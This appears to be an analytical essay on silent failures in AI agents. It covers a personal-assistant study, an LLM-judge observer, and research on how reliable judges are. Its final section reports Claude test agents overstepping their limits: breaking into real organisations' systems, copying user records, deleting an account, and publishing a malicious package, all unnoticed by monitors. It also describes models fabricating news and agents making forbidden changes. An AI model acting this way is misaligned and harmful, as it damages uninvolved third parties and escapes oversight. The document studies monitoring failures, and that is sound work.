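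In one of the three, a customer was due a refund while both email and text messaging were down. The workflow looked up the order, paid the refund, and tried to notify the customer by email and then by text, but both failed. The programmer had written no instruction for when both failed, so the workflow moved on to its final step. Reaching that step counted as success, so the workflow raised no error and logged no warning. The output looked normal, but nobody had told the customer about the refund. In a travel scenario, the workflow likewise booked a flight and a hotel but never sent the confirmation.

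Three in 19 is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. Bholani chose the scenarios and used simulated tools and a simulated language model. Bholani also wrote the workflow that caused the failures, and another programmer could have avoided them in the same framework.

Bholani seems too pessimistic in arguing that checks at the end of a workflow would have to list every combination of failures. A check that a confirmation has gone out doesn't depend on which tools failed, and it would have caught all three cases. MeshHeal has a check of this kind, since it records which abilities a task still needs and marks the task unanswered if the agents run out of steps.

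Bholani's router also misses some failures, because it reroutes only when a tool reports an error or stops responding. If the email service returned "sent" without delivering anything, the router would record a success. Bholani did not test tools that return incorrect data.

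## Twenty-two silent failures in a personal-assistant agent

Bholani decided in advance which tools would fail. A June 2026 study by Wei Wu, an independent researcher, instead describes 22 unplanned failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that had been running continuously since March 2026. The assistant is built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. It answers its user's messages and runs about 40 scheduled jobs, which collect research papers, look for patterns in stored notes and send digests. Its models come from eight providers. By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks, which test whether rules about the system hold, for example that the model never has more than 12 tools to choose from.

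### Choosing and classifying the incidents

Wu counts a failure as silent if the system's own indicators looked healthy for some time and the error signal never reached a human in a form they could act on. An incident can qualify even if it set off an alert, as long as the alert gave no usable cause. For example, an evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because daytime jobs had used up a provider's free quota. The provider's reply explained this, but the programs that passed the error along removed the explanation. Wu concedes that others might judge two or three of the incidents differently.

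Wu investigated the incidents together with Claude, which had also helped build the system. They traced each chain of causes before repairing anything, then sorted the incidents by mechanism:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Environment and platform quirks | Code works on the development machine but not in production | A quirk killed a monitoring program, which stayed dead for seven days because nothing monitored it |
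| B. Design-assumption mismatches | One part of the system assumes something that another part doesn't guarantee | The model left out a line, every later field moved up one place, and users got a separator as a title |
| C. Error swallowing and dilution | An error gets lost, or loses its explanation, on the way to a human | The digest that failed with "Bad Gateway" |
| D. Chained hallucination and fabrication | An earlier fault puts misleading text where a model expects information, and the model builds a false account on it | The invented "platform crisis" described below |
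| E. Operational omission and forensic blind spots | Nobody carries out a necessary step, or a diagnostic tool misleads the investigators | A finished job that never ran |

Class E was the largest, with eight incidents, and class D had four. *Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine* (Wu, 2026) describes a job that never ran. The job list marked it as enabled, but nobody had added it to the machine's schedule. It missed two starts at 22:30, and the user noticed after 48 hours. A job that never starts writes no log, so there was no error to find.

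Wu found that the failing parts were all simple. The problems came from how they worked together, and the tests covered only the combinations somebody had thought of.

### How a bad character became a platform crisis

Every night, one job looks for patterns in about 290 notes. It has a model extract what it calls signals from the notes, then asks a model to combine these signals into a digest. One night this went wrong as follows:

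1. Text collected from the web contained half of a two-part character code, which is invalid without its other half.
2. The program that was writing a request to the model hit the invalid code and stopped partway, so the request was incomplete.
3. The adapter, which connects the system to the model providers, rejected the request with status code 400 and the message "Bad JSON". (JSON is a common text format for data.)
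4. The script's logging function printed this error on standard output, the channel where the next program expected the extracted signals. The error messages were then stored as if they were signals.
5. The second model received these messages with an instruction to find patterns across fields. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models, and there was no such crisis.
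6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

Wu added several defenses, including instructions to the model not to treat error messages as news. The most important repair, only three characters long, sent the log messages to standard error, a separate channel that the next program doesn't read as data.

Unlike the wrong refund, this fault showed up in an operational health signal, because the adapter returned an ordinary error code. An alert on rejected requests would probably have caught the fault that night, without anyone having to judge whether the digest was true.

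### A note that muted every reply

By default, OpenClaw prompts the agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs the user's attention. It calls these prompts heartbeats, although they are messages to the agent, not signals from the agent that it is running. The prompt tells the model to read a file named HEARTBEAT.md and follow it strictly, and to reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. OpenClaw discards that reply so that the user doesn't get a message when there is nothing to report.

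In Wu's incident, the agent had just dealt with an alert and wrote a note that the task was complete in HEARTBEAT.md, which it apparently mistook for a scratch file. Once the file contained text, the heartbeat instructions also took effect in ordinary conversation, and the model answered every message from the user with HEARTBEAT_OK. The gateway, which passes messages between the agent and the user's chat app, removed this text as designed and had nothing left to send, so the user got no replies for 13 hours.

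Wu's fix intercepts any attempt by the agent to write to the file and saves only comments there, so OpenClaw treats the file as empty. This also blocks edits that OpenClaw's documentation suggests asking the agent to make, such as adding a daily calendar check.

This incident closely resembles Azure's unreachable virtual machine, in that all the parts were running but nothing reached the customer. Huang and colleagues' proposal to send probes that imitate common uses would have worked here too. A program could send the assistant a test message every few minutes and raise an alarm if no answer arrived.

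### Tools that were not allowed to look

In the longest case, backups to an external drive failed with the error "operation not permitted". Over several weeks, Wu and Claude tested six explanations, and the evidence contradicted each one. The explanations were the drive's format, file ownership, file access lists, interference from another program, locked snapshots and a loose connection.

They found the cause in the operating system's log. macOS restricts programs' access to private data and to certain locations, and The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) lists removable volumes among those locations. Cron, the program that runs scheduled jobs, started the backup, and programs it starts don't have full disk access by default.

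The same restriction had also disabled the tools Wu and Claude were using to investigate. macOS silently denied access to the tools that list open files, access rights and snapshots, so they returned empty results, which were recorded as normal. An empty list of open files, for example, seems to show that no other program is using the drive, but the tool may have been unable to check.

Such a tool needs to report at least three different outcomes: it found something, it found nothing, or it could not search. Wu's tools now record error messages separately and label a denied request as denied. As a further safeguard, each tool could also search for a file that is known to exist. If it doesn't find that file, its other empty results are unreliable.

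The problem extends beyond disks. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), a follow-up to the June study, describes a scan for leaked passwords and keys in the same system. The scan's "no leaks" message looked the same whether it had found nothing or had been unable to run.

Wu gives the silence time of the backup failure as 60 days, but elsewhere calls the same period a 60-day investigation. Whoever tested six explanations during that investigation must have known that the backups were failing. If silence ends when a responsible human learns of the failure, it lasted less than 60 days, but Wu doesn't report how much less. Gunawi and colleagues' detection times for slow hardware were ambiguous in the same way.

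### Fail-plausible

Wu calls the invented crisis a *fail-plausible* failure, in which the system turns an internal error into fluent, believable but false output. A fail-stop processor would halt instead.

Wu considers a fail-plausible failure worse than an ordinary gray failure because its observer receives false evidence, rather than merely lacking evidence of the fault. This contrast is too sharp, because the heartbeats from Azure's unreachable virtual machine were misleading too. The bigger difference is that a fail-plausible failure also misleads the user. Azure's customer couldn't log in and knew that something was wrong, but the reader of the crisis report got a digest that arrived on time and looked like all the others.

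As with GPT-4o's flattery, this becomes a gray failure under the 2017 definition only when a reader gets suspicious. Wu's best detector was people reading the assistant's output, so failures that can fool a reader are especially dangerous.

The other three incidents in class D show how varied the material can be:

- **A misplaced alert.** The system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. The user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later. The model replied that it had received a follow-up task, and told the user to give cron full access to the disk.
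- **An invented release.** A model received a list of research papers that closely matched the user's project. It concluded that the project must have been released, and announced a version number that existed only in an internal list of changes.
- **An empty review.** A model call failed in a weekly review job. A backup script filled the review with leftover headings, and the job's status file recorded that the model had written it. The result looked good enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

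The advice about cron later turned out to be relevant to the failing backups, but Wu still counts it as a fabrication because the model had no grounds for it at the time. This is sensible, since a monitor that checked only whether the advice was right would miss how the model arrived at it.

Wu describes class D as unique to systems that use language models, but the empty review is a counterexample, because an ordinary script produced it. Language models do make such failures more convincing, since they can turn almost any text into a coherent story.

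The confirmation of the J. Novak refund was fluent and false, but the case was not fail-plausible in this sense because the agent had no earlier error message to turn into a story.

### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu divides the causes of nearly every incident into three parts. The *trigger* is the event that starts it. The *amplifier* is a flaw in the design that lets a small fault spread. The *concealer* keeps people from noticing. The three main incidents can be broken down like this:

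| Incident | Trigger | Amplifier | Concealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform crisis | An invalid character | Error messages shared a channel with data | The model turned the errors into a normal-looking digest |
| Muted replies | The agent wrote notes in the wrong file | Text in that file changed how the model answered every message | The gateway removed the replies |
| Failed backups | macOS denied access to the drive | Every program started by cron had the same restriction | The diagnostic tools returned empty results |

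Separating triggers from amplifiers and concealers helps in deciding what to repair. Wu argues that the possible triggers are endless, because another odd character will always arrive from outside. The amplifiers and concealers are part of the system, so its owner can remove them. Filtering out the invalid character would have blocked only one route to the invented crisis. Moving error messages to their own channel also blocks any other error that would have traveled the same way.

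Several parts of a system can hide the same failure. When the gateway was down for nine hours, three alarms should have gone off. A quiet-hours filter suppressed both alert channels, including the one for emergencies. Another program detected the outage but only wrote a warning in its log. A restart script reported success without checking that the gateway was working. Wu concluded that an alarm must never depend on the component it reports on.

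According to Wu, every failure that recurred did so because the earlier repair had addressed only the trigger. In one case, a script was missing a line that loads a software library. Two days after the repair, an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight other scripts. Wu now turns each lesson into a written rule and then, where possible, into a program that scans all the code for violations. By the end of the study there were 23 rules and 14 scanners, and no failure covered by a scanner had recurred. But the study lasted eight weeks, and some scanners had existed for only part of it.

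Repairs can also cause silent failures of their own. A new helper program, meant to retry failed steps, silently stopped twenty scripts partway through.

### How long the failures lasted

Wu reports silence times from 13 hours to 60 days, although the nine-hour outage falls outside that range. How long a failure stayed silent depended more on the type of cause than on how complicated the code was. Bugs in the code were found soonest, because a test or the next run exposed them. The failures that stayed silent longest involved the machine's schedule, the operating system's permissions, or monitors that nobody was checking.

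Wu suggests that operators publish percentiles of silence time alongside the usual repair times. In this system, finding a silent failure took roughly 10 to 100 times as long as fixing it. This is a good suggestion, provided that operators state exactly what marks the end of the silence time, because the backup case shows that this is easy to leave unclear.

The figures also leave out any failure that was still silent when the study ended, and there was probably at least one. In September 2026, Wu found that two jobs had been saving empty notes for about five months, so the failure began around late April. The jobs passed their text to another program in a form it couldn't read. The program discarded the text, saved a note containing only the name of a setting, printed "recorded" and reported success. It did this 327 times, and the notes went into the search index and the nightly digest.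 Wu discovered the problem by accident, when a count that should have been positive came out as zero. The failure had stayed silent about two and a half times as long as the longest in the June study.

### Who found them

A human found about 70% of the failures by looking at what the assistant delivered. Typical remarks were that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. Wu then set aside 30 minutes a week to use the assistant as an ordinary user would, with no programming allowed, and continued to find more this way than the automated checks did.

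The 70% is a rough estimate, because the study gives no exact count and describes some of the other ways of finding failures only as "high" or "rising". People also can't have found all of these failures by reading text. Wu later labeled 24 incidents, including these 22, and judged that 16 had left no output whose content could reveal the failure. That leaves at most eight that someone could have found by reading, but 70% of 22 is about 15. In at least about half of those 15, the user must have noticed something else, such as a message that never came. Software can detect a missing message without understanding language, and Panorama's PENDING status does something similar when it waits for the result of a request.

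Wu found that unit tests and pre-release checks caught almost none of the 22 failures. Wu acknowledges that this is partly because of how the study selected failures. If a test had caught a fault, the fault would never have become a silent failure, and Wu would not have counted it. The tests may have prevented hundreds of other failures.

The figure of 4,286 tests also overstates the contrast for the early incidents. On April 8, according to Wu, the system passed all 692 of its tests and satisfied all 17 of its governance rules. That day the user reported getting no notifications about new papers for three days. Scheduled jobs had been starting without their settings, so they sent WhatsApp messages to a placeholder phone number.

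Sixty-seven of the governance checks passed without testing anything. The program that runs the checks looked for their code in one field, but these checks stored it in a field with a different name. The program ran an empty instruction for each of them and recorded a pass. Wu found this only after deliberately breaking a rule to test a new check, which still passed.

### What the audit could have prevented

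After the first 15 incidents, Wu went back over each one and asked whether the governance checks that existed at the time could have caught it, and whether the checks added since would stop it from happening again:

| Result | Incidents, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Existing checks could have prevented it | 0 |
| Existing checks could have given a partial warning | 2 |
| The audit had never considered that kind of problem | 12 |
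| Newer checks would at least half block a repeat | 13 |

Wu concludes that an audit prevents old failures from returning but doesn't predict new ones. The zero is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the sample again excludes failures the checks had already stopped. The 12 incidents of a kind the audit had never considered are more informative, since they suggest that running the existing checks more carefully would not have helped much. The figure of 13 blocked incidents is Wu's own judgment of what the new checks would do, and it includes partial successes.

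Lou's harder test of Oathkeeper, in which most failures yielded rules that caught nothing else, points the same way with less room for judgment.

### One assistant, judged by its builders

The study covers one assistant on one operating system. Wu owns, runs and uses the assistant, and suspects that an unusually attentive owner explains part of the 70%. In a company with thousands of customers, someone who notices a shallow digest can rarely repair it. Silence times there might be longer than those reported, because a complaint must first reach an engineer who believes it.

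Nobody independent checked the classification. Wu and Claude assigned the classes, and had to reconstruct two early incidents afterwards. Claude had also helped build the system and write the postmortems and the manuscript. The system's code and all 22 postmortems are public, so others can verify the counts and dates. The causes Wu and Claude gave are harder to verify from these records, because they also wrote the explanations. The labels in the follow-up study came from them too.

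The step-by-step accounts are therefore more valuable than the percentages, because they show that such failures can happen and how, even if the 70% figure would be different elsewhere.

There is some evidence that silent failures are common in other agents. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures, about one run in six. But both of its task sets involved software security, and it looked for security flaws that standard checks had missed. It supports Wu's claim that passing tests can hide failures in agents, but it can't confirm how often a personal assistant invents a crisis or how long its owner takes to notice.

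## An automated observer that reads the agent's output

People discovered most of the silent failures in the last section's personal assistant by looking at what it had delivered. Wu and Claude then built a program to do part of this checking, and Wu reported in October 2026 how well it worked. Every morning at 6:30, the program reads the digests and reviews the assistant has sent. It looks for fail-plausible output, which is fluent but false text that can result from an internal error. It reports what it finds but does not change the assistant.

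### Five text rules and a judge

The observer has two layers. The first is a set of five fixed rules drawn from past incidents:

| What the rule looks for | Incident behind it |
|---|---|
| Error codes, status messages or retry notices in text meant for the user | The invented "platform crisis" |
| A weak source, such as a blog, presented with phrases like "research shows" | Invented claims built on unlabeled material |
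| Exact phrases from earlier fabrications | The announcement of a release that never happened |
| Claims that one thing "is essentially" another from a different field, with no label for the strength of the evidence | Forced analogies presented as insights |
| Filler repeated three or more times, headings with no text below them, or a separator where a value belongs | The weekly review made of leftover headings |

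If a rule fires, the text goes to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge checks whether the source material supports the claims, whether the text answers a question nobody asked, whether it presents system messages as outside news, and whether it is an empty shell produced by a backup script. The judge must quote its evidence, and ordinary software discards any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the text. If no quotations remain, the verdict becomes "clean".

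Searching the agent's output for the judge's quotations guards against invented evidence, but it can also discard good verdicts. *TenetBench* (2026), which tests language models against professional codes of ethics, checked the quotations behind 1,343 of its judge's verdicts. Only 62.3% appeared word for word in the answer. In 288 cases the judge had only left out formatting symbols, and in 133 it had shortened or reordered the passage. The other 85 quotations were not in the answer at all. A strict search would have rejected all 506 of these verdicts, although only 85 were unsupported. Stripping the formatting first would have saved more than half of them.

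By default, the judge runs only when one of the five rules fires, so days when none fires require no model calls. However, the judge also never reads a text that passes all five rules. Wu hopes it will recognize new kinds of fabrication, but it will see a new kind only if the text happens to break an existing rule.

### Known cases and new ones

Wu tested the five rules, without the judge, on 14 texts:

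- They caught 6 of 6 fail-plausible texts from past incidents.
- They raised 0 false alarms on 4 normal texts.
- They caught 0 of 4 fabrications of kinds that no rule had been written for. These included an invented conference acceptance, an invented co-authorship, and an error described in ordinary words instead of codes.

The first result is expected, since the rules came from those incidents, but it does show that the observer would catch a close repeat. Four normal texts are too few to tell us much about false alarms, because a detector that wrongly flagged half of all normal texts would still pass all four one time in 16. The third result is the most informative, because an invented conference acceptance can be worded exactly like a real one. No rule about wording will catch it, so somebody has to check whether the conference accepted the paper.

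Many failures also leave no text to read, including 16 of the 24 incidents that Wu labeled. Of the other eight, three were fully within reach of an observer that reads content and five only partly, for example because the false text appeared in a live chat that the observer doesn't scan.

### Switching off the rules

A detector that does nothing looks the same as one with nothing to detect. Wu had learned this from the 67 governance checks that ran empty instructions and passed. The observer therefore has to go through a sabotage test. For each of the six past cases, the test program switches off the one rule that should catch it and runs the case again. The observer should now miss the case. If it still flags the case, that rule was not needed to catch it. The observer missed all six, as it should have. The test runs automatically and fails if the observer misses a past case with every rule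 on, flags a normal text, or still catches a case after its rule is switched off.

Other researchers introduce defects into the system being watched instead of changing the monitor. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) describes seven copies of a valid agent run, each with one deliberate defect. The checks caught all seven, and in each case only the check responsible for that defect fired. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) reports worse results from 1,084 altered versions of ten workflows. Test suites that mostly checked whether the task had succeeded caught only about half of the permission violations. The comparison suites caught only 19% to 28% of the alterations that removed a restriction on an agent. An agent can often finish its task just as well without the restriction, so a check for task success can miss the change.

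A sabotage test depends on realistic test material. Wu later found an alert that was supposed to fire when no language model was available, but it searched for a phrase the monitored program had never written. The alert's test passed because the test itself supplied the phrase. The alert would also have passed a sabotage test, since switching it off would have left the invented case undetected. The observer's six cases avoid this problem because they come from texts the assistant actually produced.

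### Rules written before the results

The people who build a detector usually also decide when it is ready, and they want it to succeed. To limit this bias, Wu borrowed *pre-registration* from experimental science, where researchers write down how they will analyze their data before they look at it.

The observer first ran in shadow mode. Its verdicts appeared in a daily report but did not affect the assistant's quality scores or alert anyone. Before reading the shadow results, Wu set three conditions for putting the observer into force:

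1. No recurring false alarm remains unfixed.
2. The observer has made at least one confirmed catch, or has raised no alarms at all.
3. Days without a finding cost almost no model calls.

The first run produced a false alarm: about ten sources used the same star-rating field, and the rule against repeated filler flagged it. Wu fixed the rule that day, and the observer then raised no alarms during the 26 days of the registered shadow period. It met all three conditions and took effect on July 26, 2026.

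The second condition is weak because a broken detector that never fires would meet all three. Wu argues that waiting for a real failure could keep a useful detector in shadow mode forever, and that changing one setting is enough to switch it back. That is a fair reason to accept the risk, but the conditions mainly established that the observer was harmless and left open whether it worked.

Another set of rules covered the analysis of the live period. They fixed which days counted and who would decide whether an alarm was correct. Any silent failure that a human found first would count as a miss, and a quiet period had to be reported as an absence of evidence. Wu writes that these rules were frozen before the live period, but dates them to July 31, five days after it began. By then an audit had examined the first day's reports. There were no alarms to judge, so the delay is very unlikely to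 have changed the result, but it is still a lapse in a study whose main recommendation is pre-registration.

The live period was meant to last 14 days. The rules excluded one day because its record didn't show the observer's mode, and another was lost because the computer was off. The observer issued no verdicts in the remaining 12 days.

*Precision* is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct:

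precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

With no alarms, live precision is zero divided by zero, so Wu reports it as undefined. An observer that was switched off would also have gone 12 days without a false alarm, so that record does not show perfect precision. Detection speed is also unmeasured. The daily schedule only guarantees that if the observer catches something, it does so within about 24 hours.

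Nobody found a relevant failure during the 12 days, but two found soon afterwards give a little more evidence about what the observer misses. The assistant marks its sources with symbols for five levels of reliability. On August 18, Wu noticed that a nightly digest had used a symbol outside this set and promoted a social-media source to a higher level. Later in August, Wu noticed that nearly all the digests' citations came from a single month. The first repair only moved the bias to the other end of the archive, but it passed 22 tests because none of them checked which months a reader would see.

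The observer raised no alarm about either problem, or about anything else in 56 further daily records up to October 5. If the rule about human discoveries applied to this later period, both problems would count as misses, making the live record no catches and at least two misses. Wu has since turned both discoveries into new automatic checks.

### The observer's own silent failures

Wu's incident log for the observer contains ten silent failures from the study period. In one, the observer read only the first 2,000 characters of a complete text. The sample ended mid-word, and the observer confidently reported that the text had been cut off. A human opened the full text and found it intact.

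Wu says this incident is why word-for-word evidence is required, but that requirement alone might not have prevented it. The judge could have quoted the last few characters of its sample, and the search would have found them in the full text even though they didn't support the accusation. The more relevant fix was to mark where the sample leaves text out and to tell the judge about it.

Two more of the ten incidents concern the switch from shadow mode to live mode. Just before the planned switch, Wu checked the setting and found that it had no effect, because the program that started the observer never loaded the file containing it. The observer would have stayed in shadow mode indefinitely. On the first live day, an audit found that the observer added its verdicts to the list of problems only after the program had prepared the list for scoring. The reports stated that the verdicts affected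 the scores, but the scores were the same as they would have been in shadow mode.

A disconnected observer would also have been quiet for those 12 days and would have met all three conditions for going live. The observer's ordinary operation alone did not expose any of the ten failures. People found them by investigating suspicious reports, auditing the code and testing the switch before relying on it.

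### How reliable LLM judges are

The study gives no accuracy figure for the observer's judge. The offline test left out the judge, which also never ran during the 12 live days. Other researchers have measured how accurately judges assess agents' transcripts, with very mixed results.

An automated judge can give consistent verdicts that are wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. The benchmark scored each conversation by comparing the final database with the correct one, while a judge read the transcript. When the judge graded the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark only 56.2% of the time. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed. In one of these, the agent politely canceled a reservation that the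 airline's policy did not allow it to cancel.

Two people then labeled 120 of the conversations. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database, and 55 that were correct in every respect. Im compared several judges with a simple rule that checks only whether the task called for a change and whether one occurred:

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct conversations failed, of 55 |
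|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

The strongest judge caught every forbidden change once it had the policy document, but it also rejected most of the correct conversations. The simple rule got a perfect score on forbidden changes because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for none, which is exactly what the rule checks. Across all 53 conversations where the people judged the decision about changing data to be wrong, the rule caught 24 and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34. Most of the cases the rule missed involved a change that was due but had the wrong content or timing. The rule would also miss the refund to the wrong J. Novak, because a refund was due and one occurred.

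Im's experiment also reproduced the observer's sampling problem. In some runs, a model that received only the first 800 characters of each message had to approve each change before the agent could make it. In one case, the order's status appeared at character 950. The model rejected a valid change five times because it could not confirm the status, and the customer's request failed.

Judges also disagree with each other. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems of cooperating agents and found that 75% of failures raised no error and produced a plausible but unusable answer. Three judges were given the final answers, the correct answers and the same list of failure types. They often agreed on whether an answer was wrong, but not on how. When one system apologized that its tools could not answer the question, one judge classed this as an empty answer and another as a wrong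 fact. This disagreement affects the 75% figure, because the paper appears to count wrong facts as silent failures and empty answers as explicit ones. The judges also had trouble recognizing timeouts and crashes, because they had no record of how the run had ended.

In *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make payments, one judge caught 99.1% of the transfers that a fixed check had confirmed as unpermitted, while another caught only 64.4%.

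A high detection rate can be misleading. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and had judges grade both versions. One judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply. For four types of fault, such as paying a refund without checking eligibility, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. But it flagged the correct versions just as often, because these faults left the reply unchanged. A smaller judge had a detection rate of 99% but was useless because it flagged nearly every run (397 of 400).

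Wu's sabotage test removes the rule but keeps the fault. Mohammadi's method complements it by removing the fault while keeping the judge. A trustworthy alarm should disappear in both tests.

When Mohammadi told the first judge's model to check every step, it flagged all 200 faults of those four types and none of 100 correct runs. It still rarely compared the reply with the steps. For another type of fault, Mohammadi added an invented statement to the reply, for instance that the agent had canceled a subscription. The judge caught one of these statements all 8 times, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. Wu's observer has to find this type of fault. Both of Mohammadi's models were small, so a stronger one may do better.

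Sometimes a judge detects a problem but nothing acts on it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 test conversations, but the automatic quality gate failed none of the conversations. The paper attributes this mainly to how the judge was connected, rather than to the judge missing the defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had noted suspected bugs in 125, but the gate never used these notes because it reacted only to missing replies, crashes and a few fixed checks. The observer had the same kind of fault on its first live day.

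Judges do best with narrow questions. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, gave its judge 109 specific criteria, with one clean and one deliberately broken example for each. The judge was right in 98.2% of 654 verdicts. On coding agents, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that judges and people agreed strongly on specific checks, such as those on file reading, but that the judges struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions over a long log. The observer's judge must answer broad questions, such as whether the sources support each claim, so it will probably be less accurate than the spreadsheet judge.

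### What the observer can take over

The observer can take over the repetitive part of the human reader's work, looking for error messages and empty headings in every digest, which people get tired of doing. The sabotage test gives good reason to trust the fixed rules for these known patterns, as long as the observer is running and someone receives its alarms.

The observer can't yet replace a person who notices something new. Wu therefore kept the weekly half hour of ordinary use, but now spends less of it on known patterns. The observer also can't check the other monitors. In August and September 2026, Wu went through the assistant's code, asking what each monitor would report if the thing it checked had already failed, and found faults that had produced no text for the observer to read. One monitor, which verified an audit log, reported "ok" even if someone had deleted the entire log.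 Another counted two measurements as passes although nobody had ever taken them. A weekly health check had passed for three months while testing the last backup model instead of the main one.

The observer would not have helped J. Novak either. The confirmation contained no error code, filler or suspicious phrase, so no rule would have fired and the judge would never have read it. Even if the judge had read it, the payment tool's reply, "processed", appeared to support everything in it.

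## Claude test agents that acted on outside systems unnoticed

In 2026, Claude models took actions on computers and websites belonging to people unconnected to Anthropic. Anthropic was running the models in evaluations and for internal work, not for customers. In the most serious cases, where the models broke into real organizations' systems, they also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how a customer's agent would behave, but they are better evidence about monitoring, because almost nobody noticed them. The organizations that Claude entered weren't expecting anything from it, unlike the owner of Wu's assistant, who read its digests, and J. Novak, who was waiting for $84.

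### Offline exercises with an open connection

The break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises, a common way to test hacking skills. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to find secret information, called the flag, on a target machine. Irregular, a company that builds such tests for Anthropic, supplied the environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

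To find out the most a model can do, Anthropic runs these tests without the classifiers (programs that detect and block prohibited activity) and monitoring that guard released models against misuse. The models still had their safety training. Anthropic says the missing safeguards would have blocked what happened.

In September, Anthropic published a more detailed assessment of four incidents, which involved seven runs. Each run included about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

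| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | The model used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Entered the systems of a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and copied user records; in one run it also deleted an account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
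| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Entered one company's system and copied files | The model recognized that the company was real and stopped |

### From January to the August discovery

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, and the earliest of the others happened in April. Anthropic found none of them until late July. It began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and identified three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

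The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in, so a small sample would almost certainly have missed them. This rate doesn't show how often the models attack real systems when they can reach them, because Anthropic didn't say how many of the runs had a working connection.

A similar test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, suggests a much higher rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case the model tried to get a software maintainer to accept malicious code. AISI itself identified the incident in July and says that it caused no real-world harm.

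Anthropic's July review also missed one incident, the January break-in. To save time, the company had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look, and the search overlooked a set of transcripts from agents that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts, including the one recording the break-in, in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. The break-in had gone unnoticed for six to eight months, longer than any failure Wu reported, and like the empty notes in Wu's assistant, it was found during work on something else.

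Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. They came from its own red team (staff who test models by attacking or misusing them), many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments and subagent logs. Anthropic first searched for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

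Finding the known incidents again is a useful check, like running Wu's observer on past cases, but it is weaker evidence about incidents that look different. The reviewer was also a Claude model, and models from the same company tend to share errors. Anthropic's conclusion covers only severe cases, so there could still be milder ones like those it reported in October.

### Who saw what

Several parties could have noticed the intrusions while they were happening:

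| Party | What it could have noticed | What it did notice at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Transcripts that recorded every step | Nothing |
| Irregular | An open connection in its own environment | Nothing |
| The two organizations Anthropic reached first | An intruder in their systems | Nothing |
| PyPI | A malicious package | Its automatic checks removed the package in less than an hour |

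Anthropic and Irregular both wrongly believed that Claude had no internet access, and Claude's instructions said the same, so neither company could correct the other. Anthropic lists several precautions that could have exposed the problem: testing every route to the internet before the evaluations began, monitoring the logs in real time, or reading the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards.

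Anthropic had been expanding its monitoring of agents that its staff used, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that this work missed evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward.

Ordinary operational signals could have helped in two of the incidents, where the target became unavailable mid-run. Irregular's environment automatically shut down the internal research model's target after 24 hours, and the early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. Both models carried on, although they could no longer solve the exercise as intended. An alert for runs that continue without a target would have given a person a reason to look, without requiring a judgment about the model's conduct.

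The January run also contained a more direct signal. When Opus 4.6 recognized that it couldn't finish the exercise, it used a command meant to end the task, but the command failed because of a configuration mistake in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, in which it also entered the third party's machine. Each attempt was an accurate report that something was wrong, but none reached a person. Wu put this kind of lost error in class C.

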